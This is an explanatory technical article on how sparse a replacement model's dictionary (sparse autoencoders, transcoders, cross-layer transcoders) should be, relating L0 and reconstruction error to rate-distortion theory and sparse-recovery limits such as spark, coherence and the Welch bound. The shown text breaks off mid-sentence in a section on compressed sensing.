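# Choosing how sparse and how accurate a replacement model should be: rate-distortion theory and its limits

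## Replacement models, active features and reconstruction error

A replacement model is a copy of a neural network in which researchers have replaced some components with substitutes that people can interpret. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network does by analysing its internal computation. The substitutes are *features*, learned elements that in good cases each stand for something recognisable, such as Polish surnames or the start of an acronym. A large replacement model has millions of features, but only a few dozen to a few hundred are active on any one word of text, and these active features serve as the explanation. Allowing more of them makes the copy more accurate but the explanation longer, so researchers must choose how many to allow. An obvious place to look for a rule is rate-distortion theory, a branch of information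 theory that relates the length of a code to the error it leaves.

The networks discussed here are transformers, as are most language models. A transformer splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, the *residual stream*. Each layer updates this vector in two steps. An attention block first moves information between tokens. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then passes each token's vector separately through a row of neurons and adds the result back. A replacement model substitutes for the MLP blocks and keeps the attention blocks. Researchers use these models to trace *circuits*, the chains of features through which a model turns a prompt into an output.

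### Why single neurons are hard to read

Most neurons in large language models are *polysemantic*, meaning that each fires for several unrelated things. This makes individual neurons hard to interpret, even though they are the natural unit to read. Some neurons do respond to one recognisable thing, but these seem to be rare. A *concept* is a true underlying direction in the data, which researchers know for certain only when they generated the data themselves. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) attributed polysemanticity to *superposition*, in which a network needs more concepts than it has dimensions and training packs the extra ones in along overlapping directions.

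*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, which stores two concepts in one number. Each concept is either present (1) or absent (0), and the stored number is $h = c_1 - c_2$. A positive $h$ means that $c_1$ is present, and a negative $h$ means that $c_2$ is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero, the same value as when both are absent. If each occurs independently on 1% of inputs, both occur together on one input in 10,000. Overlap therefore causes few errors as long as concepts are rare. But reading the concepts back takes a nonlinear step, which here means separating positive from negative values. The best linear readout recovers half the variance of each concept, however rare the two become.

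Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, as Shi and colleagues also point out. If the directions for two concepts are at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both concepts even though the directions do not overlap. With or without superposition, the neuron is the wrong unit of analysis, and researchers need a way to find the directions.

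### What a dictionary reads and what it rebuilds

A *dictionary* is a full set of learned features, and its *width* is their number. Each feature (some papers write "latent") has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature activates on a given input, and a decoder vector, the direction it writes. For an input vector $x$ and a target vector $y$, the dictionary computes activations $a$ and a reconstruction $\hat{y}$:

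$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most activations to zero. In the standard recipe, training minimises a squared error plus a sparsity term,

$$\mathcal{L} = \|y - \hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(a),$$

where $S$ grows with the amount of activity and $\lambda$ fixes how much that activity costs. The main architectures share this structure and differ in the choice of $x$ and $y$.

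| Architecture | What it reads | What it rebuilds |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | An activation vector at one place in the network | The same vector |
| Transcoder | The input of one MLP block | The output of that block |
| Cross-layer transcoder (CLT) | The residual stream at each layer | The MLP outputs of all layers, with each feature writing to its own layer and every later one |

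An SAE describes what a vector contains. It does not describe how the next MLP block transforms that vector, so anyone tracing a path from an early SAE feature to a late one still has to pass through the original neurons, and the strength of the connection changes with the input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, introduced transcoders as a way round this. Because a transcoder stands in for the whole block, the direct contribution of feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ at the same token is a simple product,

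$$a_i \,\bigl(d_i \cdot e_j\bigr),$$

with $d_i$ the decoder vector of the earlier feature and $e_j$ the encoder vector of the later one. Only $a_i$ depends on the prompt. The dot product is fixed once training ends.

Transcoder features appear to be about as readable as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M, a small open language model, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. It is less clear which kind reconstructs better at a given sparsity. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders equal or better, but Shi and colleagues report that transcoders were strictly worse on Gemma 2 2B in Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope release. Uneven tuning may explain the disagreement.

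A cross-layer transcoder goes a step further. In the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained at Anthropic, the reconstruction at layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from the features of that layer and every earlier one:

$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The loss combines the squared errors of all layers. A single feature can then replace the duplicates that separate transcoders would have to learn at each layer, which shortens the circuits. Training takes a lot of compute, because the number of decoder weights grows with the square of the number of layers.

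### Measuring sparsity and error

Two numbers describe a trained dictionary. *L0* is the average number of features active per token; where the researcher fixes the number in advance, the usual symbol is $k$. *Reconstruction error* is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \hat{y}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \bar{y}\|^2}$$

The denominator is the error from always predicting the mean $\bar{y}$. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the dictionary does no better than predicting the mean.

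A small example shows how the number of active features and the reconstruction error change together. Suppose that an MLP block's output at one token is $y = (6, 3, 2, 1)$, that the mean output is zero, and that the dictionary has four features, each writing along one axis. The squared length of $y$ is $36 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 50$.

| Active features | Reconstruction | Squared error | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
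| 1 | (6, 0, 0, 0) | 14 | 28% |
| 2 | (6, 3, 0, 0) | 5 | 10% |
| 3 | (6, 3, 2, 0) | 1 | 2% |

Each extra feature removes less error than the one before. (A real FVU averages over many tokens before dividing.)

If we add a fifth feature that writes along $(2, 1, 0, 0)$, it can rebuild $(6, 3, 0, 0)$ on its own at the right strength. This brings the FVU to 10% with one active feature instead of two. But the new feature merges two directions that the narrower dictionary kept apart, so a good L0 and FVU don't guarantee a good explanation. A feature pointing along $y$ itself would bring the error to zero with $k = 1$ and explain nothing. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about the limiting case, where an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature could rebuild every vector perfectly while being "completely structure-less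 and uninteresting".

FVU also does not measure the model's predictions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction from *replacement*, which is how closely the whole copy's predictions match the original's, and shows that the two can diverge.

### Four ways to set the number of active features

The most direct method is TopK, which Gao and colleagues scaled up to a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. For each token, the encoder keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so L0 equals $k$ by construction and the loss needs no sparsity term. In the example above, setting $k = 2$ keeps the 6 and the 3.

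TopK uses the same number of features on every token, however much information the token carries. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduces a method that ranks activations across a whole batch of $n$ tokens and keeps the top $n \times k$. Each token then uses $k$ features on average, but in the paper's tests the count ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. Many of the lowest counts were on the marker that opens a text, which carries almost no content. When the dictionary is in use there is no batch to rank, so it keeps activations above a fixed threshold, estimated from the smallest activations kept during training. At equal average sparsity, BatchTopK reconstructed better than TopK on both models tested, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B.

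The older method, an L1 penalty, encourages sparsity indirectly by setting $S(a)$ to the sum of the activations. This pushes weak activations to zero but also shrinks the strong ones. With $\lambda = 3$ in the example, the best activation on each axis is the true value minus 1.5, with a minimum of zero, so 6, 3, 2 and 1 become 4.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. Three features are active and the FVU is 15.5%, compared with 2% if the same three were at full strength. This shrinkage is the main reason researchers moved away from L1.

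*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with JumpReLU, which gives every feature its own learned threshold $\theta$. Activations above $\theta$ pass through unchanged, and those below become zero. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the number of active features, whatever their size. In the example, a feature is kept if it removes more than $\lambda$ of squared error, so $\lambda = 3$ keeps three features, $\lambda = 5$ keeps two and $\lambda = 10$ keeps one, all at full strength. Training is difficult because a small change in a threshold usually changes nothing on a given token and so gives no gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate the gradient of the *average* loss from activations close to the threshold. That gradient is zero when keeping an activation at the threshold reduces the error by $\lambda$. The coefficient is, in effect, the error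 reduction required to justify one more active feature, and the method does not determine what it should be.

It is also hard to tell in advance which L0 a given sparsity coefficient will produce. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) therefore penalised the squared distance from a target L0. This helps but does not guarantee the target, because the penalty weakens as the count approaches it. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a JumpReLU cross-layer transcoder with such a penalty, aiming for 360 active features per token, and ended at 452 for this reason.

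### From dictionary to attribution graph

The replacement model is the original model with transcoder features in place of every MLP block. When run on its own, it drifts from the original because errors in early layers feed into later ones. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer model. With the largest one, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases, which excluded easy predictions.

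To study a single prompt, researchers make a corrected copy of the replacement model. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values the original model produced, and at each layer and token they add back whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. With these corrections, the copy gives exactly the original's output, and would do so even if the dictionary were very poor. An *attribution graph* shows the copy's computation. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the candidate outputs, and its edges show how much each node contributes to later ones. The corrections appear as *error nodes*. With two active features in the example above, the error node would carry the vector $(0, 0, 2, 1)$. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one.

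A lower L0, meaning fewer active features per token, makes the graph smaller but leaves more of the computation in error nodes. A ten-token prompt yields about 880 feature nodes at an L0 of 88 and about 2,350 at an L0 of 235.

### One point on a curve

For a given training method and width, a researcher can train a series of dictionaries at different sparsities and plot error against L0. The *frontier* is the curve showing the lowest achievable error at each L0, and the *operating point* is the L0 and error of the dictionary a researcher trains and uses. Ameisen and colleagues report operating points for their largest dictionaries on two models, with an L0 of 88 and an error of about 11.5% on the 18-layer model, and an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

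The shape of the curve is little help in choosing the number of active features, because it has no elbow where adding more suddenly stops reducing the error. Zhuo and colleagues trained separate cross-layer transcoders with an average of 5 to 20 active features per layer and found that FVU falls as $k^{-0.13}$, where $k$ is that average. Each doubling of $k$ cuts FVU by about 9% of its value, for example from 30% to a little over 27%.

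Measures of feature quality do not settle how sparse a dictionary should be either. Gao and colleagues found that a higher L0 makes features harder to explain by simple patterns of tokens, but makes the dictionary better at isolating expected properties such as sentiment. They also found that everything degrades once L0 approaches the dimension of the vector. McDougall and colleagues had a language model write and test explanations of features, and saw no significant loss of interpretability at higher L0. They add that the field has no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality.

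In practice, researchers choose the sparsity by experience. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds after looking at which settings gave readable graphs. McDougall and colleagues released cross-layer transcoders with L0 targets of 50 and 150 and left the choice to the user. The model card for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, from the same release, suggests an L0 of 30 to 60 for most work with single-layer dictionaries. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used ready-made SAEs with an L0 near 100 because people believe them "to be reasonably useful", and transcoders selected by hand with values from 70 to 115. These choices are sensible, but none follows from a principle, and they differ by a factor of three or more. An attribution graph comes from one dictionary, so the researcher has to pick one point on the curve before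 tracing any circuit. Can theory or experiment show that one point is the right one?

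## Shannon's rate-distortion function and the sparse code

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed in papers of 1948 and 1959, gives the smallest number of bits needed to encode data so that a receiver can rebuild it within a given error. The *rate* is the number of bits used per item, and the *distortion* is the average error of the rebuilt copy. In a sparse dictionary, the list of active features is the message and the reconstruction error is the distortion. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) makes this comparison explicit by using L0, the number of active features, as the rate. It also adds a third axis for features that mix concepts. But L0 is a good substitute for bits only under certain conditions, and a code can be excellent by Shannon's standard without explaining anything.

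### The least information for a given error

The *rate-distortion function* $R(D)$ is the lowest rate that keeps the average distortion at or below $D$. Shannon's central result is that it equals the solution of a minimisation problem:

$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat{x}\mid x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(x,\hat{x})]\,\le\, D} I(X;\hat{X})$$

Here $d$ is the distortion measure and $I(X;\hat{X})$ is the *mutual information* between the source and its reconstruction, the number of bits by which knowing $\hat{X}$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. The minimum runs over every rule for assigning reconstructions to source values, including random rules. A rule that copies $X$ exactly gives no distortion but conveys all the information in $X$, whereas one that ignores $X$ conveys none and gives a large distortion.

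Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Rate Distortion Theory*, prove the result in two halves. No code with distortion $D$ can have a rate below $R(D)$, and some codes have rates as close to $R(D)$ as we like. The second half uses a simple code in which the sender and receiver share a list of $2^{nR}$ random sequences, each $n$ items long. The sender looks for a sequence close enough to the data and transmits its number on the list. If $R$ is above $R(D)$ and $n$ is large, the search almost always succeeds.

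For a Gaussian source with variance $\sigma^2$, and with squared error as the distortion, the function is

$$R(D) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D} \qquad \text{for } D \le \sigma^2$$

and zero for larger $D$, because guessing the mean every time already gives a distortion of $\sigma^2$. The formula is a difference between two uncertainties. Before the message arrives, the receiver's uncertainty is the entropy of the source, $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e\sigma^2)$. Afterwards the receiver is still missing an error with a mean square of at most $D$. The entropy of that error is at most $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e D)$, since a Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given mean square. Solving for the distortion gives $D = \sigma^2\,2^{-2R}$, so each extra bit cuts the error to a quarter.

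Only codes for long blocks of data approach this limit. A sender who encodes each number separately with one bit can do no better than transmit its sign, which leaves 36% of the variance as error. Encoding many numbers together, still at one bit each, can reduce the error to nearly 25%, even when the numbers are independent. A dictionary encodes each token separately, so its rate may be well above the lower bound $R(D)$.

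### Dividing bits between components

An activation vector has many components, and some vary more than others. Suppose that there are two independent Gaussian components with variances 4 and 1, and that the distortion is the sum of their squared errors. Since a bit cuts a component's error to a quarter, the next bit does most good where the most error remains. The best plan is to spend bits on the larger component until its error has fallen to the level of the smaller one, then to spend on both and keep the errors equal. For a common level $w$, this gives

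$$D_i = \min(w,\ \sigma_i^2), \qquad R_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma_i^2}{D_i},$$

where $w$ makes the errors $D_i$ add up to the total distortion.

| Total distortion | Level $w$ | Bits for the component with variance 4 | Bits for the component with variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

This is *reverse water-filling*, with $w$ as the water level. A component whose variance lies below the level gets no bits at all.

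Sanchez Giraldo and Principe (2013), in *Rate-Distortion Auto-Encoders*, point out that principal component analysis selects directions in the same way, by keeping those whose variance exceeds a threshold. They also trained autoencoders on two-dimensional Gaussian data with a correlation of 0.95, keeping both the error and an estimate of the mutual information low. Each network had ten hidden units, more than enough to copy the data exactly, but the outputs lay roughly along the first principal component. Water-filling predicts this, because the variances along the two principal directions are 1.95 and 0.05, and any water level between them assigns bits only to the first. One of the networks had purely linear units, which are almost never exactly zero, so a code can have a low rate without being sparse.

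### The price of a bit

To choose a point on the curve, we have to decide how much error reduction justifies an extra bit. Let $\mu$ be that amount, in units of squared error, and minimise $D + \mu R$. When a Gaussian component has error $D_i$, a small increase in its rate reduces the error by $2\ln 2 \cdot D_i$ per bit. We should keep adding rate until this falls to $\mu$, which happens at $D_i = \mu/(2\ln 2) \approx 0.72\mu$. Setting $\mu = 0.69$ therefore puts the water level at 0.5 and selects the first row of the table, while $\mu = 1.39$ selects the second.

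Cover and Thomas solve the general problem with the same device, a Lagrangian, which turns a constraint into a term with a price. When $q(\hat{x})$ is the overall frequency of each reconstruction, the optimal rule has the form

$$p(\hat{x}\mid x) \propto q(\hat{x})\, e^{-s\,d(x,\hat{x})}.$$

The constant $s$ rises as the penalty per bit falls. The larger $s$ is, the more closely the reconstructions concentrate around $x$.

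$R(D)$ is also convex, because a sender can use one code for part of the data and another for the rest, and so achieve any point on the straight line between two achievable points. Each point on a convex curve is optimal for some relative weight on rate and distortion, given by the slope of the tangent there. Rate-distortion theory therefore rules out dictionaries above the curve but gives no reason to prefer one point on the curve to another. In telecommunications, the cost of bandwidth or storage can set this weight. For a replacement model, setting it would require comparing the effort of following one more feature with the harm of a larger error, and there is no standard measure of either.

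The sparsity coefficient in JumpReLU training sets how much extra reconstruction error is acceptable in exchange for using one fewer active feature, much as the multiplier in rate-distortion theory does for one fewer bit. Training cannot determine the coefficient because the coefficient is part of the objective that training minimizes.

### Counting the bits in a sparse code

Water-filling selects components by their variances, which are averages over the whole source, so it sends the same components for every vector. A sparse code instead selects components separately for each vector, a difference that *Rate Distortion Behavior of Sparse Sources* (Weidmann and Vetterli, 2012) explains in the setting of image compression. JumpReLU, for instance, can keep a feature that is almost always inactive, as long as it removes enough error on the current token. Because the receiver has no advance record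 of which components were selected, the sender has to transmit their positions as well as their values.

For a dictionary of width $m$ with $k$ active features and $B$ bits for each value, the total is

$$\text{bits} = \log_2\binom{m}{k} + kB.$$

The binomial coefficient is the number of possible sets of $k$ features. If all sets are equally likely, its logarithm is the number of bits needed to specify one. With $m = 32{,}768$ and $k = 16$, this is about 196 bits, or 12.2 per feature. Specifying each feature separately would take 15 bits per feature, because it would also record their order, which does not matter. At 8 bits each, the features' values add 128 bits, for a total of 324.

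The bit count depends on two conventions. First, it excludes the dictionary, which the sender and receiver share in advance, as Mencattini and colleagues also assume. Including the dictionary leads to a different method, which selects a dictionary by total bits. Second, it depends on the chosen precision $B$. Specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits, so a dictionary with unrounded activations has no finite rate until someone chooses a precision for them.

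Sending positions is very efficient when the data are sparse. In an earlier report under the same title, Weidmann and Vetterli (2001) analysed a source that is zero 89% of the time and Gaussian otherwise. Specifying the non-zero positions takes an average of 0.5 bits per number. Any further bits go entirely to the 11% of numbers that are not zero. At a total of 1 bit per number, their bound on the error is about 0.2% of the variance, compared with 25% for an ordinary Gaussian source.

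Real image coefficients did not behave like this, because their sizes decrease gradually. For such data, Weidmann and Vetterli found that a sparse code reduces error quickly at first, but each later bit only cuts the error to a quarter, as for a Gaussian. The slow power law that Zhuo and colleagues measured for cross-layer transcoders suggests that language model activations are also closer to this gradual pattern, at least in the features that current training finds.

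For sparse data, the best rate can also depend sharply on how many bits avoiding an error is worth. Suppose only the positions matter, and each missed or wrongly reported feature counts as one error. Weidmann and Vetterli prove that the rate-distortion curve then approaches a straight line as the source becomes sparser. On a straight line, one value of an avoided error makes all points equally good, and any other value puts the optimum at one end. In the dictionary above, an average feature is active on one token in 2,048. If avoiding an error is worth 11 bits, the best policy is to send nothing, but at 12 bits it uses almost half of the full rate. Real features differ in how much error they remove, which bends the curve and makes the optimum less sensitive, but a rough estimate of what an avoided error is worth could still leave a wide range of $k$ open.

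### When L0 can stand in for the rate

L0 works well as a rate when the dictionaries have the same width, the values have the same precision and all features take about the same number of bits to name. Doubling $k$ from 16 to 32 in the example raises the total from 324 bits to 618, a factor of 1.91. Variation in the number of active features between tokens also matters little. If half the tokens use 8 features and half use 24, naming the features takes 193 bits on average, plus one bit to mark which kind of token it is, compared with 196 bits when every token uses 16.

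L0 has a theoretical justification at very high precision. In *On the Rate-Distortion Function of Random Vectors and Stationary Sources*, György, Linder and Zeger (1999) considered vectors in which some coordinates vary continuously and the rest take discrete values. They proved that the expected number of continuous coordinates equals the *rate-distortion dimension*, which describes how fast the rate grows as the distortion approaches zero. In a sparse code the inactive features are exactly zero, so this number is L0. Halving the typical error in the values takes one more bit per active feature, while the number of bits needed to name the features stays fixed and eventually becomes a negligible share of the total. Dictionaries in use are far from that limit. In the example, naming the features takes 60% of the bits at 8 bits per value.

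L0 is most misleading in comparisons across dictionary widths. The 324 bits that encode 16 features from a dictionary of 32,768 can encode only about 11 from a dictionary of 16.8 million. Gao and colleagues warn that comparing errors across widths is unfair because a wider dictionary imposes a looser bottleneck.

Features within one dictionary also take different numbers of bits to name if some fire much more often than others. An efficient code gives common features shorter names, just as Morse code gives the letter E a single dot. A feature active on one token in ten takes about 3.3 bits to name, and one active on one token in 2,048 takes about 11. Two dictionaries with the same width and L0 can therefore have quite different rates.

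### The L1 norm as a rate

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, put the sum of the activations where Shannon has mutual information:

$$R_{\text{SAE}}(D) = \min_{\mathbb{E}\|y-\hat{y}\|^2 \le D} \mathbb{E}\,\|a\|_1$$

They reject L0 because counting features ignores how strong each one is. They also want to measure how many features a network represents, not how many a researcher should allow. They calculate each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation and define the effective number of features as $e^{H(p)}$, where $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ is the entropy of the shares. Two features with equal shares count as 2, and two with shares of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. In toy networks that compressed 20 concepts into 5 neurons, the resulting measure of superposition correlated at 0.94 with the value computed from the networks' weights.

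The L1 norm is a reasonable training penalty but a poor measure of bits. One feature with an activation of 12 has the same L1 norm as twelve features with activations of 1. Among 32,768 features, identifying the active ones takes 15 bits in the first case and 151 in the second. Doubling an activation doubles its contribution to the L1 norm, but at a fixed precision it adds only about one bit to the activation's encoding. The norm also depends on the scale of the decoder vectors. If we halve every activation and double every decoder vector, the L1 norm halves, although the reconstruction and the set of active features stay the same. Bereska and colleagues tie the encoder and decoder weights, which limits this rescaling.

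Their reason for treating activations as shares of a budget is also doubtful. They state that, at the optimum, the size of an activation measures the feature's marginal contribution to the reconstruction. But setting the derivative of the L1 loss to zero shows that, at the margin, the squared error falls by $\lambda$ per unit of added activation for every active feature, whether its activation is large or small. In the earlier L1 example, with $\lambda = 3$, the activations of 4.5, 1.5 and 0.5 each leave an error of 1.5 along their own axis, so their marginal contributions are equal. Here $\lambda$ again sets a trade-off, this time between squared error and total activation, and the shares describe how activation is distributed at that value of $\lambda$.

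The effective count depends on $\lambda$. Bereska and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing width on a small network with 64 hidden neurons. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 or more, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01 it kept rising, which they attribute to the SAE splitting single features into finer ones. At 10 the penalty suppressed the features entirely. They recommend comparing counts only between networks analysed with the same settings.

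### Wider dictionaries and the limit of one active feature

Gao and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries of many widths $n$ and sparsities $k$ on GPT-4's activations, and fitted a formula for the error, measured as a fraction of the variance:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50}\; k^{\,0.26}\; n^{-0.017 - 0.042\ln k} \;+\; e^{-1.32}\; k^{-0.085}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider, and it shrinks faster when more features are active. The second term does not depend on the width. The formula applies only while $k$ is small compared with the dimension of the vector, because reconstruction becomes trivial when the two are close. Combining it with the bit count shows what more active features and a wider dictionary each achieve:

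| Width | $k$ | Bits to name the features | Error from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 16 | 196 | 52% |
| 32,768 | 32 | 362 | 47% |
| 16.8 million | 16 | 340 | 35% |
| 16.8 million | 32 | 650 | 30% |

Starting from the first row, doubling $k$ adds about as many bits as widening the dictionary 512-fold. Widening the dictionary reduces the error by 17 percentage points, while doubling $k$ reduces it by only 5 and requires sending twice as many values. If bits per token are the only constraint, it makes sense to keep $k$ low and make the dictionary as wide as possible.

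At its extreme, this policy leads to the infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature that Gao and colleagues warned about. Unlike L0, the bit count grows without limit as the dictionary widens, because identifying the active feature takes more bits. But counting bits does not explain what is wrong with the dictionary, which is that each feature stands for a whole activation vector, so reading the feature is no easier than reading the vector. The random list of sequences in Cover and Thomas's proof is a code of this type, and it can come arbitrarily close to Shannon's limit. The definition of $R(D)$ does not favour codes made of meaningful, reusable parts.

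The formula does not reach this limit because its second term keeps the error from falling below about 21% at $k = 16$, however wide the dictionary. Gao and colleagues suggest that part of each activation may be unstructured noise, which a dictionary can match only by brute force. If a 768-dimensional vector (the size in GPT-2 Small) were pure noise with equal variance in every direction, the Gaussian formula implies that describing it with an error of 10% would take about 1,276 bits. A dictionary with one active feature would then need roughly $2^{1276}$ features. No real dictionary comes near that width, so in practice the danger is that features become gradually more specific as the width grows.

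Neither bits nor error can reveal this, so Gao and colleagues judged dictionaries for GPT-2 Small by several other measures, which vary with $k$ less simply than the error does. On 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, they looked for the single feature that best predicted the answer, and found that a higher L0 helps to isolate expected properties, up to a point. They also switched off one feature at a time and measured how widely the effect spread across the model's predictions. An average feature affected the equivalent of 10–14% of the possible outputs, compared with 60% for a single coordinate of the residual stream. The effects narrowed as $k$ increased, until the trend reversed at $k = 512$.

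Another of their tests favours small values of $k$. They described each feature with simple token patterns, predicted its activations from the description alone, and ran the model on the resulting reconstruction. Wide dictionaries with few active features gave the best predictions. The descriptions could express only very simple patterns, so the test may penalise features that are meaningful but more abstract.

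It would be convenient to train one dictionary and choose $k$ when using it. Gao and colleagues tested this by changing the number of active features after training. As the number increased, the error fell until slightly past the trained $k$, then rose substantially. Adding a second loss term, for reconstruction with $4k$ features, fixed the problem but slightly raised the error at $k$ itself.

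## Classical limits on how many active features can be recovered

Rate-distortion theory deals with a code's length and error, but not with whether its active features are the right ones. Sparse coding theory addresses this question under the assumption that a vector is a sum of a few directions from a much longer list. It gives conditions under which those directions can be identified from the vector alone. If this becomes impossible beyond some number of active directions, that number is a natural ceiling on L0.

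Let $d$ be the dimension of the vector, $m$ the width of the dictionary and $k$ the number of active directions. The vector is $y = Da$, where the columns of $D$ are $m$ directions of length 1 and the code $a$ has $k$ non-zero entries. When $m$ is larger than $d$, infinitely many codes give the same $y$. The classical theorems give conditions under which the sparse code can be identified from $y$, and most of them assume that $D$ is known.

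### When only one sparse code fits

The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a combination of the others. Suppose two different codes, each with at most $k$ active directions, gave the same vector. Subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most $2k$ directions that adds up to zero, which is impossible if $2k$ is below the spark. So the sparse code is unique whenever

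$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{spark}(D).$$

In *Greed is Good*, Tropp (2004) states that this condition is both necessary and sufficient, and credits it to Donoho and Elad and to Gribonval and Nielsen.

The toy dictionary from earlier, with one feature along each of four axes and a fifth along $(2, 1, 0, 0)$, has a spark of 3 because the fifth feature is a combination of the first two. The condition therefore guarantees uniqueness only for $k = 1$, and uniqueness fails at $k = 2$. For example, the vector $(5, 3, 0, 0)$ is 5 times the first axis plus 3 times the second, and also 2.5 times $(2, 1, 0, 0)$ plus 0.5 times the second axis.

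Directions drawn at random do much better. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) point out in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* that their spark is $d + 1$ with probability 1, the highest value possible. With random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, every code with up to 384 active directions would be unique. This is a worst-case result because it holds for every such code.

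But it gives no practical way to find the code. There are about $10^{195}$ ways to choose 65 directions from 25,000, so we cannot try them all. Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general, so a method that was fast in every case would also give fast solutions to a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe are intractable. Computing the spark is at least as hard.

### The coherence guarantee

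Two fast methods find the sparsest code in favourable cases. *Orthogonal matching pursuit* picks the direction that correlates best with the vector, refits, and repeats on what remains. *Basis pursuit* uses linear programming to find the code with the smallest L1 norm among those that reproduce the vector exactly.

Whether they succeed depends on how similar the directions are. The *coherence* $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine between any two of them. Suppose that the strongest active direction has activation $a_1$. The other $k-1$ active directions can cancel at most $(k-1)\mu$ of its correlation with the vector, leaving at least $|a_1|\,(1-(k-1)\mu)$. An inactive direction can reach a correlation of at most $|a_1|\,k\mu$. Matching pursuit is certain to choose an active direction first if the former number is larger, which rearranges to

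$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

The same argument applies at each later step. Tropp shows that basis pursuit succeeds under the same condition, as do Bruckstein and colleagues. This condition covers every code and assumes a known dictionary, as the spark condition does, but $\mu$, unlike the spark, is easy to compute.

A wide dictionary cannot have a very small $\mu$. The matrix of all its cosines, $D^{\top}D$, has $m$ ones on the diagonal but a rank of at most $d$, and this forces the average squared cosine between different directions up to at least $(m-d)/(d(m-1))$. The largest cosine is at least as large as the root of that average:

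$$\mu \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d\,(m-1)}}$$

This is the *Welch bound*. With $d = 768$ and $m = 25{,}000$, it gives $\mu \ge 0.0355$, so $k$ must be below 14.6. Recovery is therefore guaranteed for at most 14 active features, even with a perfectly spread dictionary of this size. A published SAE of the same size for GPT-2 Small uses 65. Guaranteeing recovery of 65 features with the same dictionary size would require a vector with almost 10,000 dimensions.

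In actual dictionaries, the closest pair of features has a higher cosine than the Welch bound. Among 25,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the highest cosine is about 0.21, which reduces the guarantee to two active features. A single pair with a cosine of 0.5 reduces the guarantee to one active feature, even if all the other features are far apart.

Tropp's *cumulative coherence*, $\mu_1(k)$, is the largest total cosine between one direction and any $k$ others. It is less sensitive to a few similar pairs than ordinary coherence, and recovery succeeds if $\mu_1(k-1) + \mu_1(k) < 1$. In Tropp's example, an infinite sequence of directions, the cosine between directions $i$ and $j$ is $\beta^{|i-j|}$. With $\beta = 0.19$, the cumulative condition guarantees recovery of any number of active directions, because $\mu_1(k)$ stays below one half, while the ordinary condition guarantees only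 three. But the cumulative condition does not raise the limit of 14 in the GPT-2 example, because the averaging argument behind the Welch bound also applies to these totals.

### Typical codes and phase transitions

The coherence guarantee must hold even when every overlap adds up in the worst possible way, which rarely happens. Bruckstein and colleagues generated random dictionaries of 200 directions in 100 dimensions, with a coherence of 0.424. At that coherence, the guarantee covers only one active direction, but in 100 trials at each sparsity, both methods reliably recovered the true code with up to 26.

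Compressed sensing, the study of how few measurements suffice to reconstruct a sparse signal, explains this gap. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, showed that linear programming can reconstruct a sparse signal very accurately from a small number of random measurements. The required number of measurements, which here is the dimension of the vector, grows as

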